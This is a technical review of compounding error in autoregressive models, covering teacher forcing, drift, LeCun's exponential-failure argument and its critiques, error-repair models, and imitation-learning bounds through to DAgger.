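# Compounding Error in Chain-of-Thought and Autoregressive Prediction

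## Chained prediction and the gap between training and use

Autoregressive prediction produces a sequence one step at a time, adding each prediction to the input for the next. Language models generate text this way, as do many neural networks that imitate physical simulators. A learned controller that steers a vehicle has the same structure, because each turn of the wheel changes the next camera image. A mistake at one step therefore affects the input to every later step. Researchers call the result compounding error, and some have argued that it makes long outputs from language models bound to fail. The term covers several different processes, and much of the argument depends on which one is occurring.

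### How a chain runs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks one, either the most probable or a weighted random draw, and adds it to the end of the text. The model runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats until it produces a special token that marks the end. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) illustrates this with a chatbot booking a flight to Boston. At the tenth step of its reply, the first nine steps are fixed and nothing after the tenth exists yet. The model cannot go back and edit earlier tokens, though it can write further tokens that correct them.

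Chained prediction is not inherently approximate. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) points out that any probability distribution over sequences of length $H$ is a product of $H$ single-token distributions, each conditional on the tokens before it. A model with perfect single-step predictions would therefore produce perfect sequences of any length. Problems come from small errors in individual steps and from how those errors affect later steps.

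A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes or computes before its answer, is the same process divided into larger steps. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, describe it as two alternating parts. One part, the "chain rule", forms the next sub-question from the original problem and the earlier sub-questions and answers, and the other part answers it. Here a step is a whole sub-question, which may take dozens of tokens. The number of steps, or horizon (written $H$), therefore depends on what counts as a step, and a claim about "error per step" means little without that definition.

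In a simulated trajectory, each step passes a physical state to the next, such as the positions of a few thousand grains or the pressures in an oil reservoir. A network learns to map the state at one moment to the state at the next, and a long simulation applies that network repeatedly to its own output. *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* (2026) formally defines an $n$-step simulation as the one-step map composed $n$ times.

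### Teacher forcing and rollout

Training usually looks quite different from use. Under teacher forcing, the standard method, the model trains each step on correct earlier steps instead of its own. Take the sentence "I took a long walk", an example from Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. At the fourth word the model sees "I took a" and pays a penalty that depends on how little probability it gave to "long". At the fifth it sees "I took a long", even if it would have bet on "short" a moment earlier. Training discards the model's own guess and puts the right word in its place. Over a whole text $w_1, \dots, w_H$ the loss is

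$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where every word on the right of the bar comes from the training text. The arrangement is convenient, since all the correct prefixes exist in advance and the computer can work on every position at once. Rohatgi and colleagues credit the method with simplicity and scalability, and add that it seems to ignore the feedback loop in generation.

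That loop appears in a rollout, where the model runs on its own outputs, as it does in use. Per-step error can therefore be measured on correct inputs or on the model's own outputs, and only the first measurement appears in the training loss. The two errors agree as long as the inputs in a rollout resemble those in training. The growing difference between these two sets of inputs is called distribution drift. The Norne reservoir work describes two distributions over states at step $n$, one from the true simulator and one from the network's rollout. Training minimises the error under the first, but users experience the error under the second, which can be far larger.

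*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measured the gap directly, using a smaller "student" model trained to imitate a larger "teacher". On 1,000 held-out responses of more than 100 tokens each, it summed the token-by-token distance between the two models' next-token probabilities, first with the reference text as the prefix and then with the student's own text. The difference between the two totals widened as the responses grew longer. The gap also affects physical simulations. *Autoregressive deep learning for real-time simulation of soft tissue dynamics* (2026), part of a project on virtual brain surgery, compared two versions of a network over ten test simulations. The version trained purely by teacher forcing became unstable in longer rollouts, with a mean squared loss of 1.90. The version that sometimes received its own predictions during training had a loss of 0.35, and the average maximum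 error fell from 6.68 to 3.50 millimetres.

A model that predicts single steps well can still be fragile, partly because teacher forcing rewards relying completely on the input. *Towards Infinitely Long Neural Simulations* (2026) argues that the best one-step predictor on correct inputs must use the previous state exactly as given, because blurring that state discards information. The paper also argues that a predictor that relies less on the previous state is more robust in a long rollout but follows the true dynamics less accurately. The training objective therefore favors a dependence that does harm once the previous state is wrong.

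### Inherited error and drift

A wrong step can hurt later steps in two ways, and a small sum shows the difference. Zhang and colleagues split 7 × 26 into four steps:

1. 7 × 2 = 14
2. 10 × 14 = 140
3. 7 × 6 = 42
4. 140 + 42 = 182

A model trained only on one-digit products, multiplication by ten, and addition can solve 7 × 26 by chaining these operations, even if it has never seen a product like that.

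Suppose now that the third step returns 48 instead of 42. The fourth step receives 140 + 48 and correctly returns 188. The model trained on sums like 140 + 48, so it is about as likely to make a mistake on that sum as on 140 + 42. The final answer is wrong because of an inherited error, in which later steps work correctly on a wrong value.

An inherited error can change size in later steps. If the first step returns 15 instead of 14, the second returns 150 and the last returns 192. The error has grown from one to ten, although every later step was carried out correctly.

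Suppose instead that the third step returns the string "4+". The fourth step must now add 140 to something that is not a number. In the formal version of the example, Zhang and colleagues leave this case open, so the chain rule can return anything, such as 0. A real model has no such convention, and its training has not settled what it will produce. It might treat the fragment as 42, ignore it and answer 140, or write a second malformed string that makes any further step harder. The fourth step has itself become less reliable, because its input is unlike anything in training. This is drift, and *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) describes how it compounds in text. One odd token makes the context unfamiliar, which makes the model's predictions worse, and its next token takes the context further from the training data.

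To tell inherited error from drift, one can test how the model does on the same input posed as a fresh question. If its error rate there is ordinary, the error is inherited, and more training on strange inputs would not have helped, since the addition was right. If the error rate is higher, there is drift, and such training might help a good deal. A single slip can cause both, and the border is not always sharp (a third step that returned 42 million would be well formed but still very odd). Simulators tend to show both. *TRACE* (2026), which covers a simulator of granular material, reports that adding random noise to the training inputs only partly prepares a network for its rollouts. Noise perturbs each input slightly and independently, whereas the network's own errors are correlated across space and time.

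Anyone who grades real reasoning step by step also has to separate new errors from inherited ones. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, defines a step as locally valid if it follows from the previous step and adds no new mistake. If an early step wrongly reports a dog's bark and a later step uses the bark to choose an answer, annotators mark the later step wrong too, but attribute the error to the original mishearing rather than to faulty reasoning. The checking method in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) also distinguishes invalid inferences from valid inferences based on false premises. The distinction matters in practice because, as *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) warns, the first step that a checker rejects may come well after the step that introduced the error.

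Some evidence suggests that inherited error is common in written reasoning. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) split a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems into segments and used a stronger model, with human checks, to judge whether each segment was valid given the ones before it. More than 85% of the points where valid reasoning turned invalid fell in the first 30% of the solution. In 43.5% of the failed solutions, exactly one segment was invalid, and the later ones followed coherently from it. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models.

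The problem first came up in research on driving. In *ALVINN* (1988), Pomerleau trained a neural network to steer a van and warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also had to learn how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake. In the later *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau addressed this by adding 14 sideways-shifted copies of each camera image, with the steering corrected to match. In language generation, *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposed mixing the model's own tokens into training. Later that year, Ranzato and colleagues called the mismatch between training and use "exposure bias", which became the usual term in that field.

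### Three measures of failure

How bad a flawed chain is depends on how the error is measured. The strictest measure is the probability that any step is wrong. Another is the distance between the model's trajectory and the correct one. The last is only the loss on the task, such as whether the final answer is right. Four runs of the sum show how much these measures can differ.

| Answers at the four steps | Any step wrong? | Largest distance from the correct chain | Error in the final answer |
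|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 140, 42, 182 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 14, 140, 48, 188 | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| 15, 150, 42, 192 | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| 15, 150, 32, 182 | Yes | 10 | 0 |

Two mistakes cancel in the last run, so it gets full marks from an examiner who reads only the final line but not from one who reads the working. The task loss also needs to be defined separately. If answers are marked only right or wrong, 188 and 192 are equally bad.

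A simulator's error is easy to measure, for example in millimetres, by subtracting the true state from the predicted one. Texts can't be subtracted this way, so learning theorists compare the probabilities that the model and the target process give to whole sequences. They often use the Hellinger distance, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Rohatgi and colleagues use it because it limits the task loss. If each finished text is given a score between 0 and 1, the model's average score falls short of the target's by at most the Hellinger distance between the two distributions. A small distance therefore guarantees a small shortfall, but a model can also score well while writing texts quite unlike the target's.

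Zhang and colleagues bound the task loss by two terms. The first is the error the model would make on the last sub-question if every earlier step had been correct. The second is the harm from arriving at a different last sub-question. In the 188 case, the first term is zero because the model adds 140 and 42 correctly, so the whole loss of six comes from the second.

### Two meanings of "exponential"

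People who say that errors compound exponentially may mean that the chance of success decays towards zero as the chain gets longer, as in the formula $(1-e)^n$ for $n$ independent steps that each fail with chance $e$. Or they may mean that the size of the error grows without limit. If each step doubles the error it receives, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre grows to about a millimetre after ten steps and about a metre after twenty.

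A predictor can be likely to make an error without its errors growing large, and its errors can grow large even if it is unlikely to make one. Suppose a simulator is off by a thousandth of a millimetre at every step, but its errors never build up. If any error counts as failure, it fails at the first step, yet its trajectory stays accurate over any horizon. Now suppose a controller has a 1% chance of slipping at the first step and no chance afterwards, but a slip doubles in size at every step. Its success rate is 99% at any horizon, but in the other 1% of runs the error grows exponentially.

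The distinction also determines which results are relevant to language models. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a learner copying an expert can make errors that grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the physical system is stable. That result concerns the size of errors when actions are continuous quantities such as forces. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that compounding appears more benign when states and actions are discrete, as tokens are. In any case, a score between 0 and 1 cannot grow without bound, and how fast it falls is a separate question.

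In this report, error accumulation means that errors persist uncorrected and add up, so the total grows polynomially with the horizon. Error amplification means that each step multiplies the error it receives, so the total grows exponentially. Many authors use these terms more loosely. Bengio and colleagues write that early mistakes "can be quickly amplified" when the model lands in a region it never saw in training, which describes drift. Rohatgi and colleagues use "error amplification" for any loss of quality that worsens with the horizon, including a penalty that grows only linearly with $H$.

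## The argument that success must fall exponentially with length

The best-known case against long outputs comes from Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award and for years the chief AI scientist at Meta. Picture every text that a model could write in reply to a question as a tree, where each branch adds one token. Some paths through the tree are correct answers, and together they form a smaller tree inside the large one. In a 2023 thread, which the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err") reproduces, LeCun let $e$ be the probability that any generated token leaves the tree of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

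$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

If $e$ is 1%, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. For any $e$ above zero, the chance of a correct answer approaches zero as $n$ grows. LeCun granted that training can make $e$ smaller but held that it cannot remove the problem. He argued that a real solution would need models that stay fluent without being autoregressive.

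The formula assumes that errors at different tokens are independent, which LeCun has not always stated. On a slide from the March 2024 Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) gave the formula without conditions, called autoregressive language models "doomed", and wrote that the flaw is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In an interview that month (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" but still concluded that the chance of a nonsensical answer rises exponentially with length. By September 2025 the slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", but its conclusion was unchanged (LeCun, 2025, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*).

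In more recent statements, LeCun criticizes language models on other grounds. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, he objects that they lack a world model, meaning an internal model that predicts what an action will lead to, and that they do not search for an answer before giving it. He also argues that training can never cover the long tail of unusual questions. The formula does not appear in the interview. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports an April 2026 talk in which he still treated language models as a dead end, this time arguing that agents built on them cannot predict the consequences of their actions. These objections are logically independent of the formula.

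### What the formula leaves out

The formula $(1-e)^n$ does not depend on a model reading its own output. A printing press that sets each letter separately, with chance $e$ of a misprint each time, produces a clean page of $n$ letters with the same probability, although no letter affects the next. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer a system that writes all its tokens at once. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, LeCun proposes a future system that first plans an answer in an abstract space, adjusting it until a scoring function rates it as good, and then passes the plan to an autoregressive decoder that turns it into text. That decoder also writes one token at a time. If the formula showed that every such process must fail, this system would fail too, so the objection must really be that current models do not plan.

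The formula also doesn't account for drift. If one wrong token confuses the model and makes the next ten tokens worse, the value of $(1-e)^n$ stays the same, because a run with one wrong token already counts as a failure. LeCun does use the word "drift" in the interview, but it fits a different argument, which needs its own mathematics. The 2023 forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes that argument from a reader who agreed with LeCun. In this version, a model can be excellent at predicting the next token of human writing and still fail at long generation, because its own text drifts away from human writing.

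The exponential also matters less than it might seem at lengths where a system works well, because when $ne$ is small, the chance of failure is close to $ne$ and grows in proportion to length. With an error rate of one in 100,000, an answer of 1,000 tokens fails about 1% of the time and an answer of 2,000 tokens about 2%. The curve bends only when $ne$ approaches one, and by then the system is failing often. Miranda (2026) estimates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of success halves after roughly $\log 2/e$ tokens, or about 70 tokens for an error rate of 1% and 700 for 0.1%. Work on the "half-life" of AI agents applies the same arithmetic to time.

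The formula could therefore be true and still do little harm. In a later draft post, *Why Energy-Based Models?*, Miranda (2026) guesses that leading laboratories have used more data, computing power and training to reduce $e$ until the usable length, about $1/e$ tokens, exceeds what people need. The evidence is circumstantial. In 2022 a person had to watch nearly every step a model took, while by 2026 long agent runs were routine. Models that had become better at repairing their mistakes would have produced the same change, so this change alone does not show that $e$ fell.

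### Constant and independent errors

A more careful version of the argument can do without independence. Let $h_t$ be the hazard rate at step $t$, the chance that this token leaves the tree given that no earlier one has. Then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$$

holds exactly, whatever the correlations between errors. Success falls exponentially if the hazard rate stays above some fixed level, so it is not enough for a critic to point out that errors are correlated. The critic has to show that the hazard rate falls as the text grows.

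The chance of success depends heavily on how fast the hazard rate falls. Suppose the rate equals $1/(99+t)$ at step $t$, so that it starts at 1% and halves by about the hundredth token. The chance of success over $n$ tokens then simplifies to $99/(99+n)$, which is 50% at 100 tokens and 9% at 1,000. With a constant 1% rate, it would be 0.004% at 1,000 tokens. Success still tends to zero when the rate falls this way, but far more slowly. The hazard rate could also rise, for instance if the later parts of a proof are harder than the opening.

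The error rate can also appear to fall because questions differ in difficulty. If each question has its own constant error rate, the runs that are still correct after 500 tokens are mostly on easy questions, so their average error rate is lower than the average at the start. A success curve averaged over many questions therefore flattens out more than a single exponential would, even if the formula is exactly right for each question.

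Correlation tends to help in this way, which conflicts with a claim by Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*. They trained small language models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and a block-stacking task called Block World. At each step the model read the current position and wrote the next one, and in testing each output became the next input. They explained the results using $(1-\varepsilon)^L$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate per move and $L$ is the number of moves in the shortest solution. They acknowledged that errors may be correlated, but called the formula an upper bound on success because positive correlation "can only reduce the actual success rate".

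At a fixed average error rate, positive correlation between errors can make error-free runs more likely. If two steps each go wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that both are right is $(1-\varepsilon)^2$ plus the covariance between the errors, so a positive covariance raises it. Longer runs are also more likely to be error-free than they would be with independent errors whenever success so far makes success at the next step more likely. With an error rate of 5%, ten independent steps all succeed 60% of the time. If half the problems have an error rate of 10% per step and the other half never go wrong, the average rate is still 5%, but 67% of ten-step runs succeed. If each run has errors at every step or at none, 95% of runs succeed at any length.

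Mannem and colleagues meant a correlation in which an error at one step makes the next step harder. That cannot lower the chance of an error-free run either, because the run already contains an error by the time the next step gets harder. It does lower the chance of recovering from an error, which is a separate measure of success. Their other reason for thinking the formula optimistic is sounder. The error rate may rise during a run, in which case an estimate from early steps would be too low.

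Their data also fit the formula only loosely. On Block World, their best model solved more than 93% of puzzles at every size up to seven blocks, 84% at eight and nine blocks, and 75% at ten. Under the formula, this drop would require longer solutions, but the average solution in their dataset got slightly shorter, from about nine moves at seven and eight blocks to 8.6 at nine and 8.4 at ten. The error rate per move must therefore have risen, which is unsurprising because training stopped at seven blocks.

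The Tower of Hanoi is a clearer case. The same kind of model solved the puzzle with one disk but never with two, although two disks need only three moves. With a 5% error rate per move, it would have solved the two-disk puzzle 86% of the time. Compounding cannot explain a score of zero over three moves. More likely, the model had not learned the legal moves.

### Allowing for recovery

Whether a model can recover depends on what counts as leaving the tree. On a strict reading, a token leaves the tree only if no correct answer could begin with the text so far. Recovery is then impossible by definition, but such tokens should be rare in ordinary writing, because the model can usually add that the last line was wrong and continue. On a looser reading, every mistake leaves the tree. Mistakes are common enough to measure, but many can be corrected. The argument predicts collapse at moderate lengths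 only if $e$ is large and the errors it counts can't be corrected.

In some tasks, a model cannot undo a mistake. In the puzzle experiments, one illegal move ended the run. An agent that has sent the wrong email cannot unsend it by generating more text.

For other tasks, Miranda proposes replacing the formula with a chain that has two states, on track and off track. At each step a model that is on track goes off with probability $e$, and a model that is off track returns with probability $r$, the repair rate. Let $p_n$ be the chance of being on track after $n$ steps, starting from $p_0 = 1$. The model is on track at the next step if it was on track and stayed there, or if it was off track and came back:

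$$p_{n+1} = (1-e)\,p_n + r\,(1-p_n) = r + (1-e-r)\,p_n.$$

If $p_n$ settles at some value $p^*$, then $p^* = r + (1-e-r)\,p^*$, which gives $p^* = r/(e+r)$. Subtracting this from both sides of the equation above shows that the distance from $p^*$ shrinks by a factor of $1-e-r$ at every step. That distance starts at $1-p^* = e/(e+r)$, so

$$p_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n.$$

With $r = 0$ this is $(1-e)^n$ again. With any repair at all, the chance of being on track levels off above zero. The table gives its value for an error rate of 1%.

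| Repair rate per step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The rows are almost the same at ten steps, so short tests give little information about recovery. The long-run level depends only on the ratio of $r$ to $e$, so making a tenth as many mistakes raises it as much as repairing them ten times as often.

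At 100 steps, the two-state chain gives a 0.91 chance that the model is right at the end, and $(1-e)^n$ gives a 0.37 chance that it was never wrong. The chance of an error-free run is also 0.37 in the two-state chain, whatever the repair rate. Errors come in bunches here too. With a repair rate of 0.1, the model is off track about 9% of the time in the long run, yet 37% of 100-step runs have no errors. If steps were independent with the same 9% error rate, fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs would be error-free.

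A weaker version of LeCun's conclusion holds if some mistakes can't be repaired. If the error rate stays at 1% and the repair rate at 0.1, but one mistake in ten is permanent, the chance of being on track is 0.84 after 100 steps and 0.37 after 1,000. The decline is exponential again, but about ten times slower than it would be without repair. Success on very long outputs therefore depends mainly on the rate of irreparable mistakes, which may be much lower than the rate of visible ones.

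Miranda expects repair to come largely from a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects each step. For example, the checker for Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, lets a system discard a bad step and try again. The post suggests fitting both formulas to measured success at different lengths, but reports no such measurements. LeCun could reply that the original claim doesn't cover systems with verifiers. In LeCun and Manyika, he says that systems which generate many candidate answers and select the best are "no longer pure LLMs". By that definition, the claim covers only a model that writes once, without outside checks. Even such a model might notice and correct its own mistakes, but finding out how often requires experiments on models' own text.

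### A few tokens that matter

The remaining premise is that every token carries the same risk. In the sentence "The treaty was signed in 1648", a model could swap "signed" for "concluded" without harm, but a wrong digit in the year would make the sentence false. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build a model on this difference. They call a token "key" if getting it right depends on distant context or on knowledge of the world, as with factual claims and logical connectives. Local grammar and the preceding words largely settle the rest. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key, then

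$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $e_{\text{key}}$ is the error rate on key tokens and $e_{\text{non}}$ the much lower rate on the others.

The chance of success then depends on how $k$ grows with $n$. Suppose that in a text of 10,000 tokens, key tokens go wrong 1% of the time and other tokens never do. If 9% of tokens are key, there are 900 of them and the chance of success is about 0.0001. If $k$ grows as the square root of $n$, there are 100 and the chance is 0.37. If it grows as the natural logarithm, there are about nine and the chance is 0.91. Arbuzov and colleagues favor slow growth, and also consider the case where $k$ stops growing, so that a longer text is no riskier than a short one. Their reason is that even a book-length argument draws on a limited body of knowledge and involves a limited number of critical decisions.

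The evidence that Arbuzov and colleagues cite for this does not establish it. Their most direct figure comes from earlier work that compared how well a model predicts each token with a long context and with a short one, and found that about 9% of tokens depended strongly on the long context. This supports the idea that key tokens are few. But their paper also describes the share $k/n$ as "small and stable", and if the share is stable, $k$ grows in proportion to $n$. Success would then still decay exponentially, though about eleven times more slowly than if every token were key.

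They also point to a method that compresses a model's context by 99% with an accuracy loss below 1.5%, and argue that this requires $k$ to be bounded. That result measures how much of the input a model needs to read, not how many places a long output can go wrong. A model might need only a short summary of what it has written so far and still risk an error in every paragraph.

Sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems. This gain is compatible with the simple formula, which assumes uniform, independent errors. If each solution is right 37% of the time and the wrong ones scatter over many different answers, the right answer will usually be the most common. Arbuzov and colleagues hold that such errors could not produce the gain, since more samples would only bring more failures, but the gain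 shows only that wrong answers differ from one another.

Unless the error rate on the other tokens, $e_{\text{non}}$, falls quickly towards zero as the context grows, the second factor decays exponentially whatever happens to $k$. Arbuzov and colleagues expect this error rate to fall because models grow more confident as context accumulates. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that they argued for their predicted curves from supporting evidence rather than fitting them to data.

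## How drift turns rare mistakes into quadratic loss

The formula $(1-e)^n$ leaves out drift, which does most of its harm after the first mistake. The standard theory of this harm comes from imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner copies an expert's choices from recorded examples. At each step the learner sees a state, such as a camera image of the road, and takes an action, such as turning the steering wheel, which leads to the next state. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. The simplest method, behavior cloning, uses the expert's recorded states and actions as ordinary training examples for a policy.

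Generating text is a case of imitation learning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the training text. Teacher forcing is therefore behavior cloning. The match is not perfect, because a token is simply added to the end of the text, while the effect of steering a car depends on the road. Writers are also less consistent than drivers, and the same opening can have many good continuations.

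In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) shows why cloning can fail with an example in which a person steers a car in a video game while a linear model learns to map each screenshot to a steering angle. The trained model soon drives off the road because of drift: one small steering error takes the car to parts of the road that the driver rarely visited. Underfitting and overfitting don't explain the failure, since a linear model is adequate for the task and its error on held-out data is close to its training error. More data from the same driver does not help. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that learned driving often shows a dramatic gap of this kind between held-out error and driving performance.

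### From one mistake to εH²

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the harm can grow with the square of the horizon. Let $\varepsilon$ be the per-step error on correct inputs, meaning the chance that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert reaches. Let the loss at each step be between 0 and 1, and suppose for now that the expert always acts the same way in the same state and that $\varepsilon$ is the same at every step.

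Until its first mistake, the learner is on the expert's path, so it errs at the rate $\varepsilon$. The first mistake therefore comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. The training data may contain nothing like the states that follow, so in the worst case every later step is wrong too. That makes $H-t+1$ bad steps, counting the mistake itself. The expected number of bad steps is

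$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\;\le\;\varepsilon\sum_{t=1}^{H}(H-t+1)\;=\;\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}\;\le\;\varepsilon H^2.$$

The total loss also cannot exceed $H$, so Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues write the bound as $\min\{H, \varepsilon H^2\}$ in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020).

Unlike the exponential formula, this bound holds however the errors are correlated. The chance that the learner has made a mistake by step $t$ is at most the sum of the error rates up to that step, which is at most $H\varepsilon$. Each of the $H$ steps therefore adds at most $H\varepsilon$ to the expected loss, so the total is again at most $\varepsilon H^2$.

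With an error rate of one in a thousand, the worst case looks like this:

| Horizon | Expected wrong steps if mistakes stay isolated | If every step after the first mistake is wrong | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 10,000 |

At 100 steps, the same error rate produces about 49 times as many wrong steps when errors persist. The number of wrong steps grows quadratically with the horizon only while $\varepsilon H$ is small. By 10,000 steps, nearly every run has made an early mistake, so the number grows only linearly.

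Ross and Bagnell also built a small decision problem that reaches the bound. According to Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, its cost is

$$J(\text{learner}) = (1-\varepsilon H)\,J(\text{expert}) + \varepsilon H^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost. A fork at the first step produces this formula. With probability $\varepsilon H$ the learner takes the wrong branch and pays 1 at each of the $H$ steps. Otherwise it takes the right branch and copies the expert perfectly. The fork is only one step in $H$, so the average error on the expert's states is still $\varepsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the learner goes wrong at the fork 10% of the time and then loses 100, for an average of 10. That is about twice the 4.9 in the table, because all the risk comes at the start, where a mistake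 has the most steps left to spoil.

Quadratic growth does not even require the learner to get worse after a mistake. Ross and colleagues mention an earlier example by Kääriäinen about predicting a sequence, in which the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{H}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12.$$

Inherited error without drift can produce almost as many mistakes as drift. One example is a chain of yes-or-no answers in which each step should copy the previous answer but miscopies it with probability $\varepsilon$. Each step is equally reliable whether its input is right or wrong, so there is no drift, but a wrong answer persists until another miscopy reverses it. With 100 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the chain still gives 4.7 wrong answers on average.

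In both cases the total error is polynomial in $H$, so it accumulates rather than amplifies. The bound is useful only if the learner often matches the expert exactly, which is possible with tokens but rarely with continuous actions such as forces. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* also proves that, for continuous actions, even demonstrations far longer than the task do not remove the exponential growth described earlier.

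### Why whole sequences separate only linearly

The chance that the learner's sequence ever departs from the expert's grows much more slowly than the loss. The usual measure of the difference between two distributions here is total-variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If the expert sometimes chooses different actions in the same state, $\varepsilon$ becomes the average total-variation distance between the expert's and the learner's next-action probabilities, again over the states that the expert reaches. Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2020 that the bound $\min\{H, \varepsilon H^2\}$ still holds with this definition.

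To compare whole texts, imagine writing two of them side by side, one with the expert's probabilities and one with the learner's. Draw each pair of tokens so that they agree as often as the probabilities allow. As long as the texts agree, both continue a prefix that the expert could have written, and the next two tokens differ with a probability equal to the distance at that prefix. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the average distance at step $t$, the chance that the texts first differ there is at most $\varepsilon_t$. Any event that is likelier under one distribution than the other owes the difference to pairs that have split, so

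$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{expert's texts},\ \text{learner's texts})\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t\;=\;H\varepsilon.$$

The linear and quadratic bounds are compatible because $H\varepsilon$ limits the probability that the two texts ever differ, whereas $\varepsilon H^2$ limits the total loss summed over all steps. A text that departs early can incur loss at every remaining step, up to $H$ in all. One factor of $H$ therefore counts the steps where a mistake can occur, and the other counts the steps it can affect. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues use the same argument in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*: if the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the sequence with probability $\gamma$, its loss is at most $H\gamma$.

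For language models, the loss depends on whether the text is scored as a whole or sentence by sentence. If a grader gives the whole text a single mark between 0 and 1, the model's average mark is at most $H\varepsilon$ below the expert's, however badly the model behaves after its first mistake. With $H = 100$ steps and an error rate of $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the gap is at most 0.1. If every bad sentence adds to the loss, the loss can grow quadratically with the length of the text.

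A three-state example in Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, comes close to both limits. In their setting later steps count for less, and the horizon is an effective one, the sum of the weights on all steps. The expert takes a good branch 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. The learner takes them 85% and 15% of the time. Each then stays on its branch forever, earning 1 per step on the good one and losing 1 per step on the bad one. Suppose that the effective horizon is 100. The learner's probabilities differ from the expert's only at the fork, by 0.05, so the average distance over the expert's states is 0.0005. The distance between whole sequences is 0.05, exactly 100 times as much. The loss is 9.9, against a bound of 10. (The bound is twice $\varepsilon H^2$ here because rewards run from −1 to 1.)

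Adding up the steps is one way to bound the distance between sequences, but training with log loss can control that distance more directly, as the next section explains.

### Asking the expert about the learner's states

One remedy for a learner that lacks examples of its own mistakes is to collect some. For short chains, Ross and Bagnell proposed training a separate policy for each step. The policy for step one acts, the expert takes over, and the expert's choices at step two train the next policy. Each policy therefore trains on the kind of inputs it will meet in use. Bagnell explains that later policies can learn to recover from earlier errors by copying the expert's recoveries, which brings the number of mistakes back to the order of $H\varepsilon$. But training thousands of policies for a long drive is impractical.

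Ross and colleagues replaced this scheme with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which trains a single policy in rounds:

1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a policy on the recording.
2. Run the trained policy and save every state that it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

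The expert labels the states but doesn't have to control the run. If the policy steers towards the edge of the road, the car goes there, and the algorithm records the correction the expert would have made. The algorithm can also let the expert act part of the time in early rounds, because a poor first policy may otherwise fill the data with states that a better policy would never visit.

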